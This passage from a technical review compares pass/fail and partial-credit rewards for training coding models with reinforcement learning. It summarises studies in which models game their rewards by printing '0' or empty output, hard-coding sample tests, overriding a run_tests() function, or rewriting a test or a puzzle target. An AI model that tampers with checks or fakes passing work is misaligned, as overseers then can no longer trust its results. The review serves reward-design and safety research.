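| Reward | Held-out Codeforces problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

The comparison model was almost certainly trained in Lua too, although it has a Fortran name in the paper's text. The table of scores lists the Lua model with the same 23.00% it has elsewhere in the paper.

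Some of the LiveCodeBench drop may be normal variation between runs. *Agnostics* lists 16 Lua runs without the extra 0.2, some with other group sizes or sampling settings, and they scored between 19.40% and 23.00%. The second gaming run falls inside that range, and the first is less than a point below it. The comparison model is the best of the 16, which exaggerates the drop.

On the Codeforces problems the drop is 9 to 11 points, much too large to dismiss in the same way. But there are only 105 of these problems, and the paper reports no reruns for them. They are also the most similar to the training problems, so a habit of answering with drafts should lower scores the most there.

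Both models that gamed their rewards also became much better at programming. They solved 19% and 20% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, compared with 11% for the untrained model. A model can evidently learn to program and to game the reward in the same run, so a rising benchmark score doesn't rule out gaming.

*Agnostics* also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests. Models were again very likely to exploit the reward, by hard-coding the public tests and calling the result a draft answer. Most training prompts showed a sample input with its expected output, so the model could read the answers it needed. The paper gives no counts or scores for this reward. The reward is still closer to a pass-rate reward than the 0.2 reward for running is, because a pass rate also gives credit for public tests if the suite includes them.

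### A larger reward for printing anything

The *Agnostics* result is a reason to worry about the reward in *SecureCodeRL*, which gives a program a score of 0.6 out of 1 for running and printing any text. This score has a weight of 60% in the total reward. The other 40% depends on a scanner finding no security flaws, and a program that only prints one word has none. Such a program would earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 1 for a correct and secure solution.

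*SecureCodeRL* reports no gaming and presents partial credit as a success, but the evaluation is too small to support either conclusion. On 20 prompts per model, the best model passed at least one test on one prompt, and the other three passed no tests. A model that could pass a test on 2% of prompts would have at least one such success in a third of evaluations this size.

A program that always prints "0" can also meet this standard, since it passes at least one test whenever an expected output is 0. The paper doesn't show the program that succeeded. Valid syntax is no better as a check, since a one-line program that prints a word has valid syntax. Out of 20 programs, the number with valid syntax rose from 9 before reinforcement learning to 12 for the best model, and fell to 3 and 5 for the other two trained models.

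The average rewards would normally help show whether a model had learned to print arbitrary text, because such a model should score close to 0.76. But the reported averages of 0.40 or 0.41 can't include the credit for early steps, because valid syntax in 60% of programs would by itself bring the average to at least 0.47. The published figures therefore don't show how much of this credit the models learned to collect. There was also no pass/fail run for comparison.

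### Hard-coded samples after pass-rate training

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained contest-programming models on the share of tests passed. They then read by hand 700 programs that a trained model had written for LiveCodeBench, four for each of 175 problems. Sixty programs (8.6%) contained a gaming pattern. Of these, 56 hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and the other four printed a constant or a similarly empty guess.

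Of the 60 programs that used the trick, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general solution. Wu and colleagues conclude that gaming contributed negligibly to their benchmark results, and their counts support that.

From the same sample, Wu and colleagues report 566 passing programs, which leaves 134 failures, 44% of which contained gaming. However, 566 is 81% of the sample, which is hard to reconcile with their main results, where their two main models solve 56% and 63% of the same benchmark. At those rates there would be roughly 255 to 310 failures, and about a fifth of them would contain gaming. On either estimate, hard-coding the samples was a common fallback when the model could not solve a problem.

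One failed attempt in the paper shows how this can happen. The model had used most of its space for reasoning when it wrote "Given the time, we output the following solution in Python for the sample". It noted the answers the samples required, began writing out a half-remembered C++ solution, and ran out of space before finishing.

The exact reward helps to explain this behaviour:

- −2 if the model submits no code, or code that doesn't compile
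- 0 if the code compiles but passes no tests
- 5 × the share of tests passed otherwise

A model that is about to run out of space gains 2 points by submitting anything that compiles. If the suite has 20 tests and one of them is the sample, hard-coding the sample adds another 0.25. Most of the incentive to submit a stub therefore comes from the penalty for missing code, which a team could also combine with a pass/fail reward. The pass rate adds a smaller incentive to hard-code the sample answers in the stub.

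Wu and colleagues say that the model sometimes gamed edge cases for partial rewards late in reinforcement learning, but they give no count from before that stage. The model had already been trained on solutions written by other models and may have learned to do this from them. They chose the pass rate as the reward because it gives a denser signal and faster learning, and they did not train a pass/fail version whose programs they could compare.

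### Following a wrong test

*Bridging Online and Offline RL* reports counts of gaming before and after training with COBALT, a method whose main reward is the pass rate on hidden tests. The researchers took 184 problems and swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each, so that no correct program could pass either one. They then let models revise their programs after seeing a failed test. They counted a revision as gaming if it passed the incorrect test that the model had just seen its previous version fail, and also passed every correct public test.

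Qwen3-8B made 229 such revisions before training and 855 after. The number that hard-coded the wrong answer rose from 73 to 435. In a second 8-billion-parameter model, hard-coding rose from 9 cases to 40. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the revisions into types, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples.

These figures are weaker evidence about partial credit than they appear. They count revisions, so a model that alternates between satisfying a correct test and a wrong one adds several cases on a single problem. The trained models had also gone through an earlier round of reinforcement learning, which the paper describes only as the standard single-attempt kind, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the pass-rate reward.

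This may not be gaming at all. Every test in training was correct, and the reward came from hidden tests, so hard-coding a public test earned almost nothing. The researchers hypothesize that the models learned to follow test feedback without checking whether it was right, a habit that would also be useful under a pass/fail reward. When the researchers added wrong tests to the training data and left the reward unchanged, the number of hard-coded cases in Qwen3-8B dropped to 15.

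### A loophole under a pass/fail reward

Research on gaming under pass/fail rewards has focused on tampering with the test harness, usually in environments with a deliberate loophole. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program earned 3 points for passing every test and another 0.5 for compiling.

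The loophole is a name. Each problem statement mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines its own function with that name, the new function takes the place of the real one, and the program only has to pass whatever checks the model has written. A function that returns immediately is enough. The model also found less blatant versions:

- It printed the results of the tests without checking them.
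- It wrote tests that expected its own wrong answers.
- It checked only the simple examples in the problem statement.
- It wrote a comparison function that never reported a mismatch.

The prompt doesn't suggest any of this, and the model hardly ever did it before training. In an earlier version of the environment, with the same loophole and a pass/fail reward, the untrained model tampered or tried to in 0.09% of its attempts, or about one program every four or five steps at 256 programs per step. Yet in every run without countermeasures, the model began exploiting the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps.

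At evaluation, the trained model replaced the test function without solving the problem 79% of the time, and did both another 14% of the time. The evaluation used different names for the function, so the model had learned something more general than to write "run_tests".

The 14% results from the reward giving a correct program 3.5 points whether or not it also replaces the test function, so training does not discourage the replacement. Once the model replaces the function in nearly every answer, it no longer needs a correct solution to earn the points.

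These runs show that a pass/fail reward doesn't protect against tampering when a program can replace the code that tests it. All of them used pass/fail, so they don't show whether it encourages more tampering than partial credit would.

### A single test that the model can edit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simpler environment around an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine a list of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and a space for the answer, and another contains the test. The model can solve the puzzle honestly, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly how often the model cheats.

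The training reward is 1 if the test file reports success and 0 if it doesn't, plus a reward for correct formatting. This is a pass/fail reward, but each puzzle has only one verdict (K = 1), so the pass/fail and pass-rate formulas are identical. The results are therefore evidence about editable tests, not about the choice between the two rewards.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward. Only two learned to cheat, and the others improved at the puzzle. When the models were first trained on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, several that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of its solutions (fewer than 200) contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate reached 96% at the final evaluation, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed close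 to zero.

The cheating solutions had entered the training data through a filter that kept every solution that passed the test. Such filters are common, and a team that uses one on another model's output could pass tampering on to its own model before choosing a reward for reinforcement learning.

The earlier training also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the o4-mini examples, replaced the test in almost all of its cheating attempts. Qwen2.5-3B, which had not seen them and discovered cheating during reinforcement learning, always changed the target instead of the test. Both models had the same reward, so the kind of shortcut depends partly on what a model has learned beforehand. This fits Mroueh's result that training preserves the starting mix of passing programs.

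*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment, with cheating in 10% of its example solutions. A model trained only on the test result again quickly learned to exploit it.

Tampering of this kind also occurs outside purpose-built environments. Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of it from production training at frontier labs, and Wong and colleagues list frontier models that overrode or bypassed the code that evaluated them. Both papers use these cases to show that the exploit is realistic, not to compare pass/fail with partial credit, so the cases aren't evidence against either reward.

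### Both rewards in one environment

Wong and colleagues also ran their LeetCode environment with partial credit, so their results are the best evidence on whether the reward affects how much models tamper. They replaced the 3 points for passing every test with 3 times the share of tests passed, and kept the 0.5 points for compiling. A program that successfully replaced the test function earned 3.5 points under both rewards.

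Tampering became dominant slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the two rewards had led to about the same amount of tampering. The models trained with partial credit appear to have ended up slightly better at solving problems honestly.

Models had their first successful case of tampering at about the same time under both rewards, but took slightly longer to adopt the loophole under partial credit. Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 cases had a lower average advantage with partial credit, so each one had less effect on the model.

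They attribute the lower advantage to a higher average reward in the group. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the other 15 programs in a group of 16 all have the same pass rate, the only program to pass every test still gets the maximum advantage, 3.87. The advantage drops only when the other programs' pass rates differ. If eight pass 20% of the tests and seven pass 60%, it is about 2.36. A pass-rate reward therefore slows tampering most on problems where honest attempts vary widely in quality.

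This environment also makes it hard for partial credit to help. Partial credit protects against tampering only while tampering is unreliable, and replacing a function takes a line or two and works nearly every time once the model has learned it. The two rewards might differ more clearly with a loophole that took many attempts to exploit.

Wong and colleagues also count only one kind of gaming as reward hacking, in which a program passes its own version of the test function but fails the real one. If a program hard-codes the two examples in the problem statement and leaves the test function alone, they class it as "incorrect", along with honest failures. Under pass/fail, that program gets only the 0.5 for compiling, but under the pass rate it gets extra reward for each of those examples in the test suite. The finding of equal amounts of reward hacking under the two rewards therefore covers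 only tampering with the test function. It leaves out hard-coding, the shortcut that partial credit is most likely to encourage.

### Two runs that broke down

Two of the runs with partial credit failed in another way. The model's answers suddenly grew longer until they all hit the length limit, and it stopped solving problems. Only one of these two runs had the loophole. Wong and colleagues did not see this failure in runs that used the pass/fail reward without further changes to the training.

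Wong and colleagues suggest that partial credit can penalise a decent program in one group more heavily than a useless answer in another. For example, a program that passes 80% of the tests in a group with 15 correct programs gets an advantage of −3.87. An endless, meaningless answer in a group where half the programs score zero and the rest score slightly more gets only −1. GRPO may add to the problem because it averages over the length of an answer, which discourages each token of a long bad answer less than each token of a short one. They consider this a smaller factor because the pass/fail runs had the same bias.

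A long meaningless answer receives almost no reward, so producing one is a failure of training rather than a way to game the tests. This failure counts against using partial credit to train better coding models, although two runs are too few to estimate how often it happens.

### The kind of shortcut and the amount

A quick look at the percentages would suggest that models game pass/fail far more. They tampered in 79% of cases in the LeetCode environment and 96% in the worst Countdown-Code run, compared with 8.6% for the model trained on the pass rate in *X-Coder*. But the high figures all come from environments where the researchers had left the tests open to tampering:

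| Study | Reward | Deliberate loophole? | Shortcut observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agnostics* | 1 for all tests, 0.2 for running with a wrong answer | No | Empty programs, or printing "0" |
| *Agnostics* | Credit for passing only the public tests | No | Hard-coded public tests |
| Wu and colleagues | Pass rate, with a penalty for missing code | No | Mostly hard-coded samples |
| Wong and colleagues | Pass/fail | Yes | Replacing the test function |
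| Wong and colleagues | Pass rate | Yes | Replacing the test function |
| Khalifa and colleagues | One pass/fail test | Yes | Rewriting the test or the puzzle |

Models tampered about the same amount under both rewards when the same loophole was available. An open harness is enough to explain the high percentages, and there is no good evidence that either reward leads to more gaming overall.

There is better evidence that the two rewards lead to different kinds of gaming, because the observed shortcuts match those expected from the reward formulas. Models printed "0" or hard-coded the samples in setups where an incomplete program could earn some reward for doing so. Neither shortcut would earn anything under a pass/fail reward with a varied test suite. *Agnostics* supports this most directly, since it tried two forms of partial credit and the models exploited each with a shortcut suited to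 it. Tampering earns full marks under both pass/fail and partial-credit rewards, and models learned it under both.

Nobody in these studies read a pass/fail model's failed programs the way Wu and colleagues read theirs, so there is no count of special-casing under pass/fail. A model that had learned in earlier training to hard-code samples might keep doing so even if it received no reward for it. The LeetCode runs could provide the comparison without new training if someone sorted the "incorrect" programs from both rewards into genuine attempts that failed and hard-coded answers.

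## How errors and gaps in the tests affect each reward

A gap in a test suite is a missing test, which lets a wrong program pass the whole suite and earn a reward of 1 under both pass/fail and partial credit. An error is a test with a wrong expected answer, which a correct program fails. The correct program then loses its entire reward under pass/fail, but only that test's share under partial credit.

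### Wrong programs that pass every test

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a gap in the tests. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A slow program that walks the whole path from each node separately still finishes in time on random trees, because their paths are short. It times out only on special shapes, such as a large tree that forms a single long chain, and random tests will hardly ever include such a tree.

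Their pipeline asks a language model for several kinds of test input: small ones that resemble the samples, random ones within the problem's limits, and ones designed to break particular flawed programs. If the answer is a category, such as YES or NO, it generates inputs for each category in place of the purely random ones. To measure the resulting suites, they treated "passes every test" as a prediction that a program is correct:

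precision = correct programs that pass / all programs that pass

recall = correct programs that pass / all correct programs

Gaps in the tests lower precision, and errors lower recall. Measuring either requires knowing whether each program is correct without relying on the tests being judged. To find out, He et al. ran programs on the official tests for problems from the contest site AtCoder, and submitted them to Codeforces for problems from that site.

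The first version of the paper, *HardTests*, reported that precision was 11.3 percentage points higher than with existing tests and recall 17.5 points higher, with precision gains of up to 40 points on harder problems. The revised version covers 26,600 problems instead of 47,000 and puts the average gains at 11.2 and 11.0 points. Its comparison with TACO's tests gives these figures:

| Programs written by | Precision, TACO | Precision, new tests | Recall, TACO | Recall, new tests |
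|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 93.2% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

The new tests have slightly lower precision on human programs. He and colleagues note that weaker programmers more often write code that is correct but too slow, which large tests catch. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the human ones.

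On the hardest problems, only 17.8% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% for the new tests. Even a suite that rejects most wrong programs can have precision this low. If 1% of a model's programs are correct and 5% of the wrong ones pass, then about 10 correct programs and 50 wrong ones pass out of every 1,000, for a precision of 17%. Gaps therefore matter most on problems that the model rarely solves. Switching between pass/fail and partial credit doesn't help, because all 60 programs get a reward of 1 under both.

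He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a pass/fail reward on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, pass@1 fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% with the new ones. Pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the new ones, a difference of eight problems between the two trained models. Better tests probably helped, but the new suites had both fewer errors and fewer gaps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

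Gaps can also stop a model from learning. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 10,000 random problems from the synthetic collection KodCode. Rewards quickly rose to nearly 1, leaving almost no differences within groups for the model to learn from. The trained model averaged 56.7% over several benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 57.2%. Filtering out easy problems and those with few tests raised the average to 57.7%, and adding generated tests raised it to 58.8%. Ye and colleagues blame wrong programs that passed, but easy problems would have the same effect, and DeepCoder's developers had rejected KodCode as too easy.

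### Suites with two or three tests

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied test gaps in a setting that ruled out most tampering. Its 32 small repositories had read-only tests, a separate process for running them and no leaked answers. The remaining weakness was that each task had only two or three sample tests.

One task asks for the largest possible greatest common divisor of two numbers computed from an input a. The public tests use only a = 3 and a = 7, and both have the answer 1. The model learned to return 1 for every a that is one less than a power of two. This is wrong for a = 15, where the answer is 5.

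Over 60 training steps, 22.3% of all attempts passed the visible tests without being correct. Lu and colleagues then added a repair procedure:

1. Generate five new valid inputs from the problem statement and run the passing programs on them.
2. If the programs disagree, ask a second model to write boundary tests, and run the official solution to get the expected answers.
3. Accept the new tests only if the suspect program fails them and the official solution and earlier trusted programs still pass.

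The rate dropped to 2.1%. Programs that triggered a repair kept their rewards, so the drop came from closing gaps in the tests and not from penalizing the model.

The reward in these runs was close to pass/fail. A program earned 0.1 for passing every test in an easy group, 0.9 for passing every test in a hard group, and a bonus of up to 0.1 that also required passing the easy group. Passing only most of the tests in a group earned nothing. Lu and colleagues did not train with a pass-rate reward, but it would also give full marks to a program that passes two inadequate tests.

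Lu and colleagues count any program that passes the visible tests but fails their independent check as reward hacking. That includes honest mistakes that two or three visible tests miss, so the 22.3% is better read as a rate of false passes than of cheating. The model's skill also barely changed with the repairs. On separate tasks, pass@1 rose from 13.0% to 13.9% and pass@8 from 31.7% to 35.0%. Another run also reached a pass@8 of 35.0%, although 22.2% of its training attempts were still false passes.

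### Tests with a wrong expected answer

Faulty tests in software repositories often require something the agent could not have known. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes tests that require the exact wording of a message from the project's real fix. Such a test is useful to the project's developers, but it rejects correct patches that word the message differently. If it rejects every reasonable patch, the whole group earns 0 under pass/fail and the task wastes computing time.

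The difference between the rewards is clearer in contest problems. Suppose one of the large tests among the 20 for the two-number problem expects NO when the right answer is YES.

| Program | Tests passed | Pass/fail advantage | Pass-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19 | 0 | +1.29 |
| Always-NO | 14 | 0 | +0.51 |
| Slow | 8 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Special-cased | 2 | 0 | −1.37 |

With an accurate suite, the correct program would have an advantage of +1.73 under pass/fail and +1.40 under the pass rate. The error removes the pass/fail advantage but hardly changes the pass-rate one. Under the pass rate, it also raises the advantage of a program that always prints NO from +0.34 to +0.51, because the wrong expected answer is NO.

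Wu and colleagues say this tolerance is one reason errors do less damage to X-Coder's pass-rate reward. X-Coder's synthetic problems have no official solutions, so its developers run several model-written programs on each input and take the most common output as the expected answer. When they tested this method on 500 TACO problems with known answers, using eight programs per problem, the vote was wrong on 5.27% of tests.

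If errors are independent, the chance that a suite of K tests contains none is

(1 − 0.0527)ᴷ

About 44% of 15-test suites would have no bad tests. On the other 56%, a correct program earns 0 under pass/fail, while under partial credit it loses one-fifteenth of the reward for each bad test. Two-thirds of these faulty suites would have exactly one bad test, so the correct program would usually still score 14/15, or 0.93.

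Wu and colleagues add that all eight programs in a group are run on the same tests, so an error that lowers all their rewards equally partly cancels when the algorithm compares those rewards. They warn that this doesn't remove correlated errors or errors that affect some solutions more than others.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) argues similarly for much smaller partial credit. Its reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the pass rate otherwise. In the group above, this reward would produce the same advantages as a plain pass rate, because no program passes every test and GRPO cancels the tenfold change in scale.

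### Whether the errors are independent

The 44% figure probably overstates the damage to pass/fail, because X-Coder's errors seem to cluster in particular problems. For each of the same 500 TACO problems, Wu and colleagues selected the best model-written solution and ran it on 20 tests with known answers. These solutions passed 92.15% of the tests on average. If the failures had been independent, only about 20% of the solutions would have passed all 20 tests, but 85% did. The remaining 15% failed about half their tests. This clustering was measured in solutions, but the expected answers probably share it because they come from a vote among similar solutions.

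A human audit also supports this. Of the 150 synthetic tasks checked, 87.3% had correct expected answers. 94% of the faults occurred because tasks asking for a function had produced tests with empty expected outputs. A filter now removes these. If all of a task's expected outputs were empty, a program that printed nothing would get full marks under either reward.

Concentrating the bad tests in fewer problems helps pass/fail and weakens the case for partial credit. If the 5.27% of tests that are bad all belong to problems where half the tests are bad, they affect only about 10% of suites instead of 56%. But on those problems a correct program scores only 0.5 under partial credit. If most voting programs misread the problem the same way, a new program that shares their misreading passes every test and outscores the correct one under both rewards.

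The error rate is also uncertain. Using four DeepSeek-R1 programs per problem, Wu and colleagues report an error rate of 5.6% in one experiment and 10.1% in another. If errors were independent, a rate of 10.1% would leave only 20% of 15-test suites error-free. Replacing two of the four programs with ones from a different model lowered the 10.1% rate to 7.5%, which suggests that some errors came from mistakes shared by programs from the same model.

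Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added artificial noise to the rewards of an 8-billion-parameter model learning simple Python tasks. The model's validation score stayed within about 1 point of the noise-free run at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that larger losses are possible and that the overall error rate doesn't fully describe the effect on training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a different kind of noise, which flips each program's verdict independently.

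Under pass/fail, a bad test rejects every correct program each time the problem comes up, so repeated attempts don't average out the error as they would with independent noise. But if every program in a group fails, the group produces no update, whereas random noise can reward wrong programs. A bad test under pass/fail therefore mainly wastes a training problem, unless a program passes by gaming the test.

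### How many tests to use

Adding tests closes gaps, but each new test may contain an error. The table assumes that errors in different tests are independent and that each test has a 10% chance of exposing a particular bug.

| Number of tests | No errors, at 5.27% per test | No errors, at 0.5% per test | No test exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 98% | 59% |
| 15 | 44% | 93% | 21% |
| 50 | 7% | 78% | 0.5% |
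| 100 | 0.4% | 61% | 0.003% |

Pass/fail benefits a great deal from cleaner tests. Under this reward, the buggy program earns full reward only if no test exposes the bug and no test contains an error. At the higher error rate, that happens about 45% of the time with five tests (0.59 × 0.76). With 50 tests at that rate, the suites would reject nearly every correct program. At the lower rate, most problems would still have accurate suites with 50 tests.

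Under partial credit, the average scores don't depend on the number of tests. With an error rate of 5.27%, a correct program averages 0.947 and the buggy one about 0.85. More tests make each score less random, but they don't widen the gap of about 0.09.

Under partial credit, easy tests shrink the average gap in reward between a correct program and a buggy one. If a team adds 85 tests that the buggy program always passes to 15 that each have a 10% chance of exposing the bug, the average gap falls from about 0.09 to 0.014. Under pass/fail, those 85 tests do nothing to catch the bug, but an error in any one of them can make a correct program fail. Both rewards therefore work better without large numbers of easy tests.

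### What checking and sampling each fix

Running the official solution on every test, as DeepCoder's filter does, catches errors but not gaps. The official solution may also be wrong, so He and colleagues collect up to eight human solutions per problem and require two of them to give the same output on more than 90% of the inputs.

With answers checked this way, adding tests lowers recall only slightly. On the 7B model's programs, the small inputs alone gave a precision of 42.4% and a recall of 92.3%. Adding the random inputs, the category-based inputs, and the inputs designed to break flawed programs raised precision to 79.2% and lowered recall to 91.7%.

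Some correct programs still fail because a problem has several valid answers and the test accepts only text that matches the official one. About a quarter of the problems in the new collection need a special checker for this reason. Partial credit may not help much, because a program that prints a different valid answer can fail most of the tests.

*CodeScaler* offers some evidence that models learn more from training on checked tests. With pass/fail rewards, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.0% over four benchmarks after training on DeepCoder's problems, and 33.5% after training on a larger set from KodCode, which has no official solutions to check the tests against. The problems also differ, so the tests may account for only part of the gap.

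Using only the hardest tests limits how many errors a suite can contain. If 5.27% of tests are wrong, cutting a suite from 100 tests to DeepCoder's 15 would raise the chance that it has no errors from 0.4% to 44%. Using only the hardest tests also usually prevents a model from earning partial credit for memorised samples, but it can create new gaps by discarding small edge cases.

Ye and colleagues reduce that risk by keeping the shortest and longest inputs, along with tests that catch a deliberately varied set of wrong programs. This cut their suites to about a fifth, or around 20 tests. With tests generated by DeepSeek-R1, the share of wrong programs caught fell only from 95.6% to 94.7%.

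Teams that choose tests by how many programs fail them need to check the expected answers first, because a test with a wrong answer fails nearly every correct program and can look like the hardest in the suite. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the expected answers from an official solution before they select tests. DeepCoder's rule avoids it by using input length, which doesn't depend on whether the expected answer is right.

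## Experiments with rewards between pass/fail and partial credit

A pass/fail reward gives no signal when every program in a group fails, and a plain pass rate rewards programs for passing easy tests. Several teams have tried to avoid both problems. Some score tests in groups, weight them by difficulty or give more credit for later ones. Others start training on the pass rate and then switch to pass/fail.

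### Scoring tests in groups

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, compromises between pass/fail and partial credit by dividing each problem into subtasks and awarding points for each one solved. An early subtask might allow only short lists, so that a slow but correct method earns some points. An entrant can therefore score higher without completely solving more problems. *RefineRL* reports that training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 IOI problems from 90 to 109 out of 600, with up to 50 submissions per problem.

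*MiMo* (2025), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, turns this rule into a training reward. Several models first write many programs for each problem, which shows how often programs pass each test. Xiaomi then sorts the tests into difficulty levels by these pass rates and gives each level a score. There are two ways to earn it:

- Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's score only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.
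- Under the soft scheme, each test is worth an equal share of its level's score, and a program earns the shares of all the tests it passes.

The two-number problem shows how much this difference matters. Suppose its 8 small tests form one group and its 12 large tests another, each group is worth half the reward, and the answer is NO for 5 of the small tests and 8 of the large ones.

| Program | Pass rate | Soft scheme | Strict scheme |
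|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always-NO | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Special-cased | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Crashing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The always-NO program fails every test whose answer is YES. If each group contains at least one such test, the program fails every group and scores zero under all-or-nothing credit per group. Under the strict scheme, a single YES test in the easiest group is enough to give it zero, because a program that fails that group can't earn the score of any harder group. The soft scheme is a weighted pass rate, and it still ranks the always-NO program first.

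This protection depends on how the groups are formed. Groups based on input size will usually contain both answers, but *MiMo* groups tests by pass rate. If many of the sampled programs print NO, the tests with that answer will have the highest pass rates, and the easiest group could contain only those tests. The always-NO program would then get the full score for that group. A team can rule this out by running a few constant programs on each group and checking that none of them passes.

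Strict grouping still gives a slow brute-force program half the reward. This is useful when a small change would make the program fast, but less useful when the method itself can't lead to a full solution, as in the earlier grid example.

*MiMo* plots learning curves for both schemes beside a baseline but gives no final scores for the comparison. The finished model solved 57.8% of a LiveCodeBench set, up from 52.3% before reinforcement learning. But its training also included 100,000 mathematics problems and several changes to GRPO, so the gain is weak evidence of the reward's effect. The best controlled evidence on strict grouping is still Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which grouping tests by input size did not raise the final share of problems solved.

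### Weighting tests by difficulty

VeRPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps credit for individual tests but tries to stop the easy ones from dominating. It sets the weights afresh for each rollout group:

weight of a test = exp(−α × ρ) / (N + δ)

Here ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and α controls how strongly the reward favours hard tests. With α at 2, as in the experiments, the numerator is 1 for a test that no program passes and about 0.14 for one that every program passes. The constant δ only prevents division by very small numbers.

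N corrects for crowding. It is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate:

N = sum over all tests k of exp(−(ρ − ρₖ)² / 2σ²)

A test with the same pass rate adds 1 to the sum, and one with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. A hundred equally easy tests therefore together have roughly the weight one would have alone. The width σ determines how close two pass rates must be to count as similar.

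Wang and colleagues use an example to show why they need both parts. A suite has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty weights only | 13.50 | 10.85 |
| Difficulty weights with crowding correction | 0.14 | 0.41 |

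The difficulty weights count each hard test four and a half times as much as an easy one, but there are ten times as many easy tests, so A still scores higher. The crowding correction puts B ahead, though B may not be the better starting point, since it fails half of the easy tests.

The weights also don't depend on why a program passed a hard test. In the group of four programs above, only the always-NO program passes the eight large tests whose answer is NO, because the slow program times out on them. The method therefore treats those tests as hard and passing them as progress. With the settings from the published examples, the always-NO program earns 46% of the total weight, the slow program 32% and the special-cased one 13%. The gap between the first two is smaller than under the plain pass rate, but the order is the same. VeRPO corrects for the number of easy tests, not for a constant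 answer that happens to be right on large inputs.

Tests with wrong expected answers also look hard, so VeRPO gives extra credit to any wrong program that passes one.

VeRPO also calculates an advantage from a pass/fail reward and adds it to the advantage from the weighted tests. The pass/fail reward shrinks by 5% with each attempt, which favours solving a problem in fewer attempts. When no program passes every test, the pass/fail advantage is zero and the weighted tests alone determine the update.

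### What VeRPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with ten responses per problem. In one setting the model had a single attempt, and in the other it had up to four and saw the results of running its code after each one. Across six benchmarks, VeRPO beat pass/fail GRPO by an average of 1.26 points with a single attempt and 3.12 points with several. Its largest gain was 8.83 points, on Codeforces problems with several attempts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained an average of 3.53 points.

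The newest version of the paper also includes a plain pass rate in the comparison. These are the scores with several attempts:

| Training reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail (GRPO) | 31.61% | 30.50% |
| Pass rate | 29.41% | 29.64% |
| Difficulty weights | 35.23% | 30.28% |
| Difficulty weights with crowding correction | 37.62% | 31.14% |
| VeRPO's pass/fail term alone | 34.68% | 30.64% |
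| Pass rate plus pass/fail term | 35.75% | 32.00% |
| Difficulty weights plus pass/fail term | 35.11% | 30.57% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.44% | 33.07% |

The plain pass rate did slightly worse than pass/fail on both benchmarks, which agrees with most of the contest experiments described earlier.

The table also splits the 8.83-point gain into three parts. About 3.1 points come from changes unrelated to partial credit, such as the bonus for needing fewer attempts, since VeRPO's pass/fail term alone beats the GRPO baseline by that much. Adding a plain pass rate contributes another 1.1, and replacing the plain pass rate with VeRPO's weights contributes the remaining 4.7. So a little over half of the gain is evidence for the weighting itself.

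Some of these differences may be noise, since the paper reports no repeat runs. Adding a pass/fail term to the plain pass-rate reward improved the Codeforces result by more than six points, but adding it to the version with difficulty weights alone made no difference, and nothing in the method explains why. The differences on LiveCodeBench are in the same direction but much smaller.

VeRPO produced more signal than pass/fail rewards. Under pass/fail, 60% to 70% of groups had no differences in reward, compared with under 25% for most of VeRPO's run. But the plain pass rate also cut the number of such groups substantially and still finished last, so the extra signal can't fully explain VeRPO's gain.

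On software repositories, the version that Xu and colleagues adapted beat pass/fail only on the harder benchmark.

### More credit for later tests

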